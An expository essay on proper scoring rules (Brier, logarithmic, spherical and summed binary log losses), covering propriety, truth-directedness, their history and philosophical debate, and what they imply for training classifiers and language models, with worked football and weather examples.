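# Proper Scoring Rules for Training Models that Output Probabilities, and Whether Their Losses Should Be Summed over Events

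## Probability outputs and the losses that score them

A scoring rule is a function that takes a probability forecast and the actual outcome, and returns a number for how good the forecast was. A meteorologist proposed the best-known early rule in 1950 for grading weather forecasts. Statisticians, economists and psychologists have since used such rules, and in machine learning the loss that trains a classifier or a language model is usually a scoring rule. The choice of rule matters because training drives a model toward the probabilities that minimize its expected loss, and under a bad rule those are not the probabilities that fit the data. Much of the theory concerns which rules give the honest forecast the lowest expected loss, a property called propriety, and which rules always reward a move toward the truth. Another question is whether a forecast over several possibilities can be scored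 by scoring each possibility separately and adding up the results.

A football match has three possible *outcomes*: a home win, a draw or an away win. Exactly one of them happens. An *event* is any yes-or-no proposition about the result, and it may cover more than one outcome. For example, "the home side does not lose" covers both a home win and a draw. Suppose a model gives the three outcomes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the home side wins.

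### What the probabilities are about

Most classifiers compute one raw score (a *logit*, which can be any real number) for each outcome. The softmax function then turns the scores into a single distribution, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Scores of 1.61, 1.10 and 0.69 have exponentials of about 5, 3 and 2. The softmax divides each exponential by their sum, 10, to give probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The probabilities are positive and sum to one whatever the scores, and adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them. At each step of a text, a language model uses the softmax to assign a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next.

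When events can be true together, a model converts each score to a probability separately. For example, a photograph may show a dog, a car, both or neither, so a network that labels photographs applies the logistic or *sigmoid* function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), to each label's score, which gives a number between 0 and 1. In PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library, the function *BCEWithLogitsLoss* combines this kind of output with a loss for each label. The outputs need not sum to 1. Separate sigmoids would turn the three scores from the football match into 0.83, 0.75 and 0.67, which sum to 2.25.

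Those numbers would be unremarkable for a dog, a car and a tree, but for three mutually exclusive outcomes they are *incoherent*, meaning that they break the laws of probability. Forecasts can also be incoherent for reasons other than a bad sum. For example, a forecast of 0.6 for "the home side wins" and 0.5 for "the home side does not lose" is incoherent because every win is also a non-loss, so the second probability must be at least as high as the first. Training pushes separate sigmoids toward coherence because the frequencies in the data are coherent, but a model with limited data or capacity may not reach it. A softmax over exclusive outcomes is coherent from the first step of training. With only two outcomes, a single sigmoid is equivalent to a softmax, since a softmax over the scores z and 0 gives exactly σ(z) and 1 − σ(z).

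A language model can also state its confidence in text. Asked who will win a match, it might answer "the home side, 50%". The 50% is the stated probability that the answer is right, so the event being predicted depends on which answer the model gave. This number is easy to confuse with the softmax probabilities of the tokens used to write it. The network might give the token "50" a probability of 0.9, but that is the probability that "50" comes next in the text, and it has no direct bearing on the match. A stated confidence also carries less information than a full distribution, because "50%" for a home win doesn't specify how the other 50% is divided between a draw and an away win.

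### From one loss to training

A *loss* is a scoring rule on which lower is better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that Gneiting and Raftery's influential 2007 paper treats higher scores as better, while most later work treats lower scores as better. Below, lower is better.

A forecast's loss depends on the outcome, which the forecaster does not yet know. Its *expected loss* is the average loss over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. These probabilities can differ from the forecast. For example, a forecaster who thinks a home win is 70% likely can calculate the expected loss of announcing 50%. A loss is proper if, calculated with the forecaster's own probabilities, no announcement has a lower expected loss than announcing those probabilities.

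The true frequencies are unknown, so training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss over the examples in the data instead of the expected loss under those frequencies. Under suitable conditions, the average approaches the expected loss as the sample grows, which is why a property defined in terms of expected loss is relevant to training on a finite dataset.

For logarithmic losses, this procedure is equivalent to an older one, maximum likelihood. Suppose a model gave probability 0.5 to the actual result of one match and 0.8 to the actual result of another, independent match. It then gave the pair of results a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The logarithmic loss for the pair is −ln 0.4 = 0.916, which is the sum of the losses for the two matches, 0.693 and 0.223. The model with the smallest total (or average) loss is therefore the one that makes the observed data most probable.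 Berzal (2025) uses maximum likelihood to justify the standard losses for classification in *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions*.

Averaging the loss over examples differs from summing it over the events inside one forecast. Averaging over matches, for instance, does not determine how to score a single match with three possible results.

### Three losses on one forecast

Outcome i has probability pᵢ and truth value yᵢ, which is 1 if the outcome happened and 0 if it did not.

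**Categorical log loss** is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that happened:

−ln pₖ, where k is that outcome

For the football forecast, the logarithmic loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.693. Machine-learning texts call this loss cross-entropy and often write it as a sum over outcomes, −Σᵢ yᵢ ln pᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others, so only one term is nonzero. The loss is called *local* because it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. How the forecast divides the remaining 0.5 between the other two outcomes does not affect it. PyTorch's *CrossEntropyLoss* applies the softmax and this loss in one step. *Structured Proper Loss Geometries for Multiclass Classification* (Sarkar, 2026) uses this standard combination as the baseline for testing three less common losses.

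**Summed binary log loss** treats each outcome as a yes-or-no event of its own. The log loss of one event with probability q and truth value y is −ln q if the event is true and −ln(1 − q) if it is false, or in one line:

−[y ln q + (1 − y) ln(1 − q)]

The home win happened, so its loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.693. The draw and the away win did not happen, so their losses are −ln 0.7 = 0.357 and −ln 0.8 = 0.223. The total loss is 1.273.

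**Brier loss** is the sum over outcomes of the squared gap between probability and truth value:

Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here that is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38.

The losses under the other two results, and the expected losses by the model's own probabilities, are as follows.

| Result | Brier | Categorical log | Summed binary log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home win (0.5) | 0.38 | 0.693 | 1.273 |
| Draw (0.3) | 0.78 | 1.204 | 2.120 |
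| Away win (0.2) | 0.98 | 1.609 | 2.659 |
| Expected loss | 0.62 | 1.030 | 1.804 |

Two losses both called "log loss" give 0.693 and 1.273 for the same forecast and result. The summed version is larger because it also penalizes the probabilities given to outcomes that did not happen. A change of units would not reconcile the two losses, since their ratio is about 1.84 for a home win and 1.65 for an away win.

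The shared name makes the mix-up an easy one. scikit-learn's *log_loss*, a function in a popular machine-learning library for the Python language, accepts forecasts over any number of classes, yet the formula on its documentation page is the yes-or-no one. With two outcomes that does no harm, because the categorical loss of (q, 1 − q) is the yes-or-no loss of q. Someone who applied the printed formula to each of three outcomes and added the results would get the other loss. (Even with two outcomes, counting "rain" and "no rain" as separate events and adding them doubles the figure.)

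A few conventions need fixing, because software and papers differ on them.

- Logarithms are natural. In base 2 the loss of 0.693 becomes exactly 1, and every other log loss grows in the same proportion.
- The summed binary log loss has one event per outcome unless the text names a different list. With three outcomes a longer list would hardly matter: the only other events of interest are the complements, such as "no draw", and including them doubles the total to 2.546. With four or more outcomes there are events, such as "one of the first two", that are neither a single outcome nor the complement of one, and the choice of list starts to affect how forecasts compare.
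- Sums stay sums. By default PyTorch's yes-or-no loss divides by the number of outputs as well as by the number of examples, so it would report 0.424 for the football forecast where the sum is 1.273. Dividing by a constant leaves the best forecast where it was.
- Brier loss is the full sum over outcomes, which runs from 0 to 2. The maximum comes from putting probability 1 on a wrong outcome, which costs 1 for that outcome and another 1 for the true one. scikit-learn's *brier_score_loss* keeps this range for several classes but halves it for two, following custom.

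People normally use the halved version, (q − y)², to score a single probability q of a yes-or-no event, and one would score a stated confidence the same way. The model that answered "the home side, 50%" has a squared loss of 0.25 and a yes-or-no log loss of 0.693. *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), a set of teaching notes, lists these two losses beside the absolute gap |q − y|, which looks just as natural but is not proper.

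Log losses also have no upper limit. A forecast that gives probability 0 to what then happens has an infinite log loss, whereas its Brier loss is at most 2. In theory, a softmax never outputs exactly 0, but rounding can produce a 0, so scikit-learn moves probabilities very slightly away from 0 and 1 before taking the logarithm.

### Where the rules came from

Meteorologists had argued for half a century about how to grade forecasts. Glenn Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, wrote in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that an arbitrary grading system could lead a forecaster into "hedging" or "playing the system", so that he forecast something other than what he thought would occur. To avoid this temptation, Brier proposed scoring probability forecasts by the sum of squares, averaged over occasions.

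Brier's illustration has ten forecasts of rain or no rain, with rain on three of the ten occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19. A forecaster who knew the overall frequency but could not tell one occasion from another would do best to say 0.3 every time, and would score 0.42. Saying 0.2 every time would score 0.44. Predicting "no rain" with certainty on all ten occasions would be right seven times but score 0.6. Under this rule, a forecaster who cannot tell the occasions apart does better to admit it than to predict the more likely result with confidence. The Bureau had already tried the score on experimental six-hour precipitation forecasts, and Brier attributed some of the early criticism to forecasters' disillusionment at how seldom they could predict precipitation with any confidence.

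Waghmare and Ziegel credit the logarithmic rule to the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1952. Good had lectured on the subject the previous September, in a broader talk on rational decision-making at a Royal Statistical Society conference in Cambridge. He offered the rule as a way to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates, and pointed out its connection with information theory, which was then only a few years old.

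### Three meanings of "decomposable"

Writers call a loss decomposable, or additive, in senses that have little to do with one another.

A loss is *additive over events* if the loss of a whole forecast is a sum of terms, each depending on the probability and truth value of a single event. For example, the Brier loss above is the sum 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04.

A loss is *chain-rule additive* if its value for a joint forecast, such as one for a whole sentence, equals the sum of its values for the successive conditional forecasts, such as those for each word given the words before it.

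*Splitting into calibration and refinement* means dividing the expected loss into two parts. The calibration part is the loss due to mismatch between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies, and the refinement part is the loss that would remain after correcting the probabilities to match those frequencies.

The sources use "additive" in different senses. The philosopher Alexander Pruss uses it when discussing scoring rules for forecasts that assign degrees of confidence to various events and that may be incoherent. *Additive Scoring Rules for Discrete Sample Spaces* instead considers a sequence of forecasts, and examines whether totalling their scores ranks forecasters in the same order as scoring the joint distribution that the forecasts imply. Under some common rules it does not. Terms for the parts of expected loss also vary, and what some writers call refinement others call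 sharpness. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) uses "sharpness", and uses the split to warn that a complex model can reach a low loss through high accuracy while its calibration stays poor, so the loss alone is a weak guide to whether its probabilities match the frequencies.

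## Propriety and strict propriety

A little notation makes the definition of propriety exact. Let p stand for the forecaster's own probabilities (pᵢ for outcome i), q for the report, and L(q, i) for the loss of that report when outcome i happens. By the forecaster's own probabilities, the expected loss of reporting q is

L(p; q) = Σᵢ pᵢ L(q, i)

A loss is *proper* if L(p; p) ≤ L(p; q) for every coherent p and every permitted report q. It is *strictly proper* if, in addition, equality holds only when q = p. The difference L(p; q) − L(p; p) is the *excess expected loss* of q, the extra loss that a forecaster who believes p expects from reporting q instead. Waghmare and Ziegel trace the first clear statement of the condition to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy.

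Zero-one loss is proper but not strictly proper. It is 0 if the outcome with the highest reported probability happens and 1 if it doesn't, so its average over many examples is a classifier's error rate. A forecaster whose probabilities for the football match are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 expects a loss of 0.5 from reporting them. Reporting 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 gives the same expected loss, as does any other report that gives the home win the highest probability. No report has a lower expected loss, so the loss is proper, but the forecaster has no more reason to report their actual probabilities than to exaggerate them.

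### Brier loss and log loss

Take a single event with probability p, a report q and the squared loss (q − y)². The event is true with probability p, at a cost of (1 − q)², and false with probability 1 − p, at a cost of q². The expected loss is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

A forecaster who believes the probability is p and reports it honestly has an expected loss of p(1 − p). Reporting q instead adds (q − p)², which is zero only when q = p, so the loss is strictly proper. For example, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.21 if they report 0.7 and 0.25 if they report 0.5. With several outcomes, the same calculation applies to each one, and the added loss is Σᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ)².

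For categorical log loss the excess is

−Σᵢ pᵢ ln qᵢ + Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

This quantity is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of the report from the forecaster's probabilities. To see that it cannot be negative, recall that ln x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, with equality only at x = 1. Put x = qᵢ/pᵢ and add up over the outcomes with positive pᵢ:

Σᵢ pᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) ≤ Σᵢ pᵢ(qᵢ/pᵢ − 1) = Σᵢ qᵢ − 1 ≤ 0

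Reversing the sign gives the result, and equality requires qᵢ = pᵢ for every i. For the football match, a forecaster who believes 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 but reports a third for each outcome expects a log loss of 1.099 instead of 1.030. The last step of the proof requires the reported probabilities to sum to at most 1. Without that restriction the conclusion is false, as a later example shows.

### Losses that look reasonable and fail

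Absolute loss, |q − y|, has the expected value

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + (1 − 2p)q

This expected loss is a straight line in q, so its minimum is at an endpoint. With p = 0.6 it equals 0.6 − 0.2q, which is 0.48 for the honest report and 0.4 for a report of 1. Anyone who thinks the event is more likely than not minimizes their expected loss by reporting 1. Frongillo and Waggoner explain in *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation* that, in general, the best report is the mean of the unknown quantity under squared loss and the median under absolute loss. A quantity that is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise has a mean of 0.6, which is the probability, and a median of 1.

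With several outcomes, absolute loss can even favor incoherent probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* gives an example with three mutually exclusive outcomes, one of which must happen. A forecaster who gives each outcome probability 1/3 has a summed absolute loss of 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3, whichever happens. A forecaster who gives all three probability 0 has a loss of only 1.

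Replacing the straight line by a curve isn't enough to fix this. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard, in *Epistemic Consequentialism, Veritism, and Scoring Rules*, consider the gap |q − y| raised to the power 3/2 or to the power 3, where the Brier loss has the power 2. For a power a greater than 1, setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero gives

q/(1 − q) = (p/(1 − p))^(1/(a − 1))

So the odds of the best report are the forecaster's odds raised to the power 1/(a − 1), and only a = 2 leaves all odds unchanged. For example, a forecaster who thinks the probability is 0.7 has odds of 7 to 3. The best report is about 0.845 when a = 3/2, which squares the odds, and about 0.604 when a = 3, which takes their square root.

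A strictly proper loss can stop being proper if it is weighted by outcome. Suppose someone doubles the loss when the event is true because mistakes matter twice as much in those cases. Under either squared or log loss, the best report then becomes 2p/(1 + p), so a forecaster whose probability p is 0.1 should report 0.18. Giving extra weight to the rare class in a training set has this effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* reports a general result by the philosopher Ben Levinstein that weights destroy strict propriety if they depend on how the world turns out. Positive weights that depend only on which event is being forecast preserve it.

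Meteorologists often report a *skill score*, which for Brier loss is 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's average loss to that of a reference forecast such as the historical frequency. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that such scores are generally improper even when the underlying loss is proper. This is because the divisor acts like a weight that depends on the outcomes. For the Brier skill score, the gain from hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

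### The convex function behind every proper loss

All proper losses come from one construction, which can be drawn on a graph for a single event. The horizontal axis is the event's probability p, and the vertical axis is expected loss. Each fixed report q has expected loss pL(q, 1) + (1 − p)L(q, 0), which is a straight line from L(q, 0) at p = 0 to L(q, 1) at p = 1. The expected loss from reporting the true probability, H(p) = L(p; p), is a curve on the same graph.

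Propriety means that no line ever passes below the curve, while the line for report q meets it at p = q. A curve that forms the lower edge of a family of straight lines is concave (it bulges upward). The argument also runs the other way. Draw any concave curve, take the tangent at q, and read off its heights at the two edges:

L(q, 1) = H(q) + (1 − q)H′(q)

L(q, 0) = H(q) − qH′(q)

These two numbers define a proper loss. For H(q) = q(1 − q), whose slope is 1 − 2q, they are (1 − q)² and q², which give squared loss. For the entropy −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q), they are −ln q and −ln(1 − q).

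On the same graph, the line for a report q under absolute loss meets the honest curve 2p(1 − p) at p = q but has a different slope there, so it crosses the curve and runs below it on one side. A forecaster whose probability lies on that side has a lower expected loss from reporting q than from reporting honestly.

Most texts state the theorem in terms of the convex function G = −H. With any finite number of outcomes, a loss is proper exactly when

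L(q, i) = −G(q) − G′ᵢ(q) + Σⱼ qⱼG′ⱼ(q)

for some convex G, where G′ᵢ is its slope in the direction of outcome i. Strict propriety corresponds to strict convexity, meaning that the graph of G has no straight stretches. (Along a straight stretch, different reports share one tangent and so have the same expected loss, which is what happens with zero-one loss.) McCarthy stated the result and the statistician Leonard Savage developed it in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery gave a rigorous version, with the proviso that an infinite loss may arise only when the report gives probability 0 to what happened, and extended it to outcomes of any kind, such as temperatures.

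The excess expected loss is the vertical gap at p between the tangent drawn at q and the curve:

d(p, q) = G(p) − G(q) − Σᵢ G′ᵢ(q)(pᵢ − qᵢ)

Mathematicians call such a gap a *Bregman divergence*. Squared distance and the Kullback–Leibler divergence are examples. Bregman divergences needn't be symmetric. Under log loss, a forecaster who believes 0.5 but reports 0.01 adds 1.61 to their expected loss. If the belief and the report are swapped, the excess is 0.64. Savage showed that, with two outcomes, the only symmetric excess a proper loss can have is the squared difference between belief and report, up to a constant factor.

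The recipe also produces losses that few people would guess, such as the negative of the *spherical* score. This score is the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome, divided by √(Σᵢ qᵢ²), the length of the forecast as a vector. Its convex function is that length. The score is strictly proper among coherent reports, whereas without the division, the best report would put all the probability on the most likely outcome. For the football forecast after a home win, the spherical score is 0.5/0.616 = 0.811.

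### A weight over decision thresholds

For a single event, a second way to build every proper loss connects the loss to how people use forecasts. Suppose a stallholder is deciding whether to put up an awning. Putting it up on a dry day costs t, and leaving it down on a wet day costs 1 − t. If the probability of rain is p, the expected cost is (1 − p)t with the awning up and p(1 − t) with it down, so the awning is worth putting up exactly when p exceeds t.

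A forecast q can also be scored by the cost to a stallholder who acts on it. The loss is 1 − t if it rains and q was t or lower, t if it stays dry and q was above t, and 0 otherwise. This loss is proper because, judged by one's own probabilities, acting on them can't have a higher expected cost than acting on different ones. Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2012) point out in *Proper Local Scoring Rules* that almost any decision problem produces a proper loss in this way. With one threshold, the loss isn't strictly proper, because different forecasts can lead to the same decision. If t is 0.6, forecasts of 0.7 and 0.9 lead to the same decision about the awning and so receive the same loss.

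The statistician Mark Schervish proved in 1989 that every proper loss for one event is a mixture of these threshold losses, apart from technical conditions and a constant for each truth value. If w(t) is the weight on threshold t,

L(q, 1) = ∫ from q to 1 of (1 − t)w(t) dt

L(q, 0) = ∫ from 0 to q of t w(t) dt

The loss is strictly proper if and only if every interval of thresholds, however small, has some weight. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) has a short proof for smooth losses. If t is the best report for someone whose probability is t, the derivative of the expected loss is zero there:

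tL′(t, 1) + (1 − t)L′(t, 0) = 0

It follows that L′(t, 0)/t and −L′(t, 1)/(1 − t) are the same number. Call that number w(t), and integrate.

A constant weight of 2 gives squared loss, and w(t) = 1/(t(1 − t)) gives log loss. The weight at t equals G″(t), which measures how sharply the graph of G bends there. The two losses' weights differ most at thresholds near 0 and 1. Log loss has a weight of 4 at a threshold of 0.5 and about 101 at 0.99, while squared loss has a weight of 2 at both.

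In this form the excess expected loss is the integral of |p − t|w(t) over the thresholds t between q and p. Suppose the chance of rain p is 0.7 and the forecast q is 0.5. Stallholders with thresholds below 0.5 or above 0.7 make the same decision about the awning as they would if they knew the true chance. Those with thresholds in between mistakenly leave it down. At a threshold of 0.6 this mistake adds 0.1 to the expected loss, and integrating these losses from 0.5 to 0.7 with the constant weight 2 gives the 0.04 calculated earlier.

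### Propriety depends on the reports allowed

Whether a scoring rule is strictly proper can depend on which reports are permitted. Categorical log loss is strictly proper among coherent forecasts, whose probabilities sum to 1. If a forecaster may report any numbers between 0 and 1, the best report gives every outcome probability 1, because the loss is then −ln 1 = 0, its minimum, whatever happens. A softmax prevents this because its outputs always sum to 1. If a network instead has a separate sigmoid for each outcome, training on this loss would push up the output for whichever outcome happened and never push down the others, so all of them would end up near 1.

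Brier loss and summed binary log loss do not have this loophole. Each of their terms is a strictly proper loss for one event, so the best report for that event is its probability, whatever the other reports are. They therefore remain strictly proper when incoherent reports are allowed. For any continuous loss with this property, every incoherent forecast has a higher loss than some coherent forecast, whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this theorem to a line of work beginning with de Finetti and Savage. For example, reporting 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain gives a Brier loss of 0.52 whether or not it rains, while reporting 0.5 for each gives 0.50. Categorical log loss reverses this order, giving 0.51 for the incoherent pair and 0.69 for the coherent one.

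The spherical score falls between these cases because it remains proper, but not strictly proper, when incoherent reports are allowed. It divides the probability given to the actual outcome by the length of the report vector, so doubling every number in a report leaves the score unchanged. For example, a report of 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1 gets the same score as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

If forecasters can also choose the question, meaning how finely to divide up the possibilities, Brier loss favors coarse forecasts, as Pérez Carballo (2023) shows in *Generalized Immodesty Principles in Epistemic Utility Theory*. The football forecaster expects a loss of 0.62 on the three-way forecast. Forecasting only "home win" and "no home win", at 0.5 each, lowers the expected loss to 0.5. Forecasting only that the match will have some result, with probability 1, lowers it to 0. Dividing by the number of outcomes doesn't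 help, because this last forecast still has a loss of 0. Pérez Carballo proves that no reasonable loss is immune to every change of question, so anyone who compares forecasters has to set the questions first.

### Why require propriety at all?

A practical reason to require propriety is Brier's worry about hedging. Someone who reads a forecast of 0.7 wants to know what the forecaster thinks. Philosophers also use these losses to measure how inaccurate a set of beliefs is, where there is no reader to deceive, so they have a further argument for propriety.

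One argument for propriety goes back to David Lewis in 1971. If a person's own probabilities imply that some other probabilities would be more accurate, anyone who trusts the first set should switch to the second, even without new evidence. Under the power losses, this leads to odd results. With exponent 3/2, someone who starts at 0.7 should move to 0.845, then to 0.967, and so on toward certainty. With exponent 3, the same person should drift down toward 0.5.

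Blackwell and Drucker (2017), in *When Propriety Is Improper*, accept a version of this argument but deny that it leads to propriety. They argue that it forbids holding probabilities together with a loss that recommends abandoning them, and that a person in that position could change either the probabilities or the loss. Propriety is a much stronger requirement, because the loss must never recommend abandoning *any* coherent probabilities, including ones that nobody holds.

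The philosopher James Joyce tried to close the gap in 2009 by arguing that any coherent set of probabilities could be the objective chances. On his argument, someone who learned only those chances should adopt them, so a good measure of inaccuracy shouldn't recommend abandoning them. Blackwell and Drucker reply that learning the chances couldn't justify adopting some coherent probabilities. A person can coherently be certain that the chance of an event is 1 but give the event itself probability 0, which no knowledge of the chances would justify. The chance that Abraham Lincoln was assassinated is now 1, so learning the chances could never justify giving it a probability of one half. A sentence like "it is raining and I have little confidence that it is" might well have a high chance of being true, but nobody could sensibly be confident of it.

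Blackwell and Drucker also present a case against propriety itself. Someone receives evidence, miscalculates the probabilities, and then notices the error. It is surely rational to switch to the probabilities that a correct calculation would have given. Under a strictly proper loss, though, the expected loss calculated with the wrong probabilities is lowest for those same probabilities, so switching looks like a mistake. The obvious reply is that noticing the error is new evidence. They respond that this works only for a person who had already settled what to believe on discovering such an error, and that rationality doesn't require that much foresight.

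These objections concern what a rational believer must be like. They have much less force against a person choosing a loss to train a model. That person doesn't know the frequencies in advance, any division of probability among three match results might turn out to fit the data, and none of the problem cases involves anything like a match result.

Another criticism accepts that accuracy is the goal but denies that it singles out strictly proper losses. The power losses of Daoust and Côté-Bouchard give the best score to certainty in the truth and the worst to certainty in a falsehood, and they improve whenever a report moves closer to the truth. In that sense they reward accuracy as well as squared loss does. They differ in how much risk they encourage, much as school tests differ in whether they penalize wrong guesses, and perhaps doctors should be more cautious than stockbrokers. On this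 view, Lewis's argument doesn't settle the matter, because it appeals to coherence or self-trust rather than accuracy.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an attempt by Robbie Williams and Richard Pettigrew to derive strict propriety from another condition. Suppose every event on a list is given the same probability, and two thirds of the events occur. The condition is that the total loss must be lowest when that probability is two thirds, and likewise for every other proportion. Any continuous loss that is additive over events and meets this condition is strictly proper. Absolute loss fails it, because its total in this example is lowest at a probability of 1. Daoust and Côté-Bouchard object to a similar, earlier argument by Pettigrew, saying that a preference for matching frequencies is again something beyond accuracy.

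They seem to be right that closeness to the truth does not determine the loss. The deciding factor in training is that people will use the outputs as probabilities. If a model reports its actual probability of 0.7, a cautious doctor can act at a lower threshold than a bolder one. If the loss has shifted that number to 0.604, the number already reflects one attitude to risk, and anyone with a different attitude has to undo the shift before applying their own.

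The case for propriety, even if it succeeds, may not establish strict propriety. Blackwell and Drucker observe that people have no reason to change their probabilities when others merely look equally good. Campbell-Moore and Levinstein, in *Strict Propriety is Weak*, agree that the main argument supports only propriety, but show that strict propriety follows from propriety for any loss that is additive over events and always falls as a report moves toward the truth. Schervish's thresholds explain why for a single event. If a loss is proper but not strictly proper, some interval of thresholds has no weight, so moving a report across that interval leaves the loss unchanged, whether the event is true or false.

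### What propriety gives in training

In training, p is the frequency in the data and not an opinion that the model already holds. Waghmare and Ziegel give the exact result for forecasts that depend on an input, such as a photograph or the text so far. A loss is strictly proper if and only if, whatever the process behind the data, the lowest expected loss belongs only to the model that outputs, for essentially every input, the true distribution of outcomes given that input. With unlimited data, a model flexible enough to represent that distribution, and training that actually finds the minimum, any strictly proper loss leads to the same place. (The result also assumes that the forecast has no influence on what happens.)

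All these conditions matter in practice. On a finite sample, different proper losses favor different models, and a network can fit noise in its training set instead of the underlying frequencies. The result also does not guarantee an informative forecast. If the inputs do not distinguish one match from another, the optimal forecast is always the overall frequencies.

Strict propriety also does not determine how to rank wrong forecasts. Suppose an event has probability 0.1, and a model can output only 0.01 or 0.25. The excess squared loss is 0.008 for 0.01 and 0.023 for 0.25, while the excess log loss is 0.144 for 0.01 and 0.072 for 0.25. Even with unlimited data, training with squared loss would therefore settle on 0.01, and training with log loss would settle on 0.25.

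## Truth-directedness and its relation to propriety

Propriety concerns the loss a forecaster expects before learning the outcome, while truth-directedness concerns the loss afterward. For a single event, a loss is *truth-directed* if a report nearer the truth always has a lower loss, so L(q, 1) must fall as q rises and L(q, 0) must rise. Squared loss meets this condition. If it rains, for example, a report of 0.6 for rain has a loss of 0.16 and a report of 0.7 has a loss of 0.09. Zero-one loss doesn't meet it, because both reports have a loss of 0.

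With several events, Joyce, in *Accuracy and Coherence*, compares forecasts event by event. Suppose that no probability in one forecast is further from its event's truth value than in another, and at least one is nearer. A truth-directed loss must then be lower for the first forecast, which Pruss calls *strictly truer*. After a home win, for instance, probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 are truer than 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Many pairs of forecasts have no such ranking. Changing 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.6, 0.15 and 0.25 moves two probabilities toward the truth and one away from it, so a truth-directed loss may go either way. (Elimination, a stronger principle about ruling out false outcomes, does rank some pairs of this kind.)

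Comparing coherent forecasts on the outcomes alone gives the same result as comparing them on every event. The probability of a false event is the sum of the probabilities of false outcomes. If no false outcome has gained probability, then no false event has either, and no true event has lost any.

Categorical log loss is truth-directed only if forecasts must be coherent. Among coherent forecasts, a truer one always gives the actual outcome a higher probability. If incoherent forecasts are allowed, a forecaster can lower the probability of one false outcome and leave the rest unchanged, which makes the forecast truer but does not change its loss.

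Joyce requires truth-directedness because, without it, people could improve their scores by becoming less certain of truths and more certain of falsehoods. He treats a probability as an estimate of a truth value, and an estimate is better the closer it is to the actual value. One quarter is a good estimate of the truth value of "the top card is a spade", but it would be a strange guess, since the truth value can only be 0 or 1.

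Truth-directedness excludes some incoherent reports. A report of 1.2 for rain is further from the truth than 1.1 whether or not it rains, so nobody has a reason to make it. But truth-directedness alone does not exclude a report of 0.6 for rain and 0.6 for no rain. Lowering both numbers to 0.5 moves one closer to the truth and the other further from it, whether or not it rains.

In *The Dialectics of Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism*, Pruss gives a case that casts doubt on truth-directedness. Someone assigns 0.5 to heads and 0.5 to tails, and then a head injury lowers their probability for tails to 0.49. If the coin lands heads, the new forecast is closer to the truth, so a truth-directed loss must be lower. Yet it isn't clear that the injury has left this person better off, since the two probabilities no longer sum to 1.

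One possible reply is that a loss can penalize incoherence and still count 0.49 as nearer the truth on this particular toss. Under Brier loss, the injury lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.4901 if the coin lands heads and raises it to 0.5101 if it lands tails, so anyone who thinks the coin is fair expects the injury to do slight harm. The incoherence also adds to the loss, because a coherent forecast of 0.505 for heads and 0.495 for tails would lose 0.49005 after heads and 0.51005 after tails, less than the injured person's loss in both cases.

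Pruss proves that when there are infinitely many outcomes, no real-valued loss can be truth-directed for every possible assignment of numbers to events. If a forecast gives every event either 0 or 1, its loss must fall each time it gets an additional event right with no new mistakes, and there are too many sets of events for a real-valued loss to fall every time. A language model predicting the next token has a finite vocabulary, so this problem doesn't affect it.

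### One event: strict propriety is enough

For a single event, every strictly proper loss is truth-directed. This is a lemma in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989), and *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* has a short proof.

The proof is easiest to follow as a bet. Raising a report from z to y saves c = L(z, 1) − L(y, 1) if the event is true and costs d = L(y, 0) − L(z, 0) if it is false. Under a strictly proper loss, a forecaster whose probability is y must want to make this change, and a forecaster whose probability is z must not:

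yc − (1 − y)d > 0

zc − (1 − z)d < 0

Subtracting the second line from the first gives (y − z)(c + d) > 0, so c + d is positive. Now write c as

c = [yc − (1 − y)d] + (1 − y)(c + d)

The first term is positive and the second isn't negative, so c is positive. Similarly, d equals [(1 − z)d − zc] + z(c + d), so it is positive too. Raising the report therefore lowers the loss if the event is true and raises it if the event is false, which is truth-directedness. With squared loss, for example, going from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the loss by 0.16 on a wet day and raises it by 0.24 on a dry one. A forecaster whose probability is 0.7 expects the change to lower the loss by 0.04, and one whose probability is 0.5 expects it to raise the loss by 0.04.

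The lemma extends to estimates of a single quantity, such as next week's rainfall. If the forecaster's expected rainfall is always the only report that minimizes their expected loss, then when 30 millimeters fall, an estimate of 20 has a lower loss than an estimate of 10.

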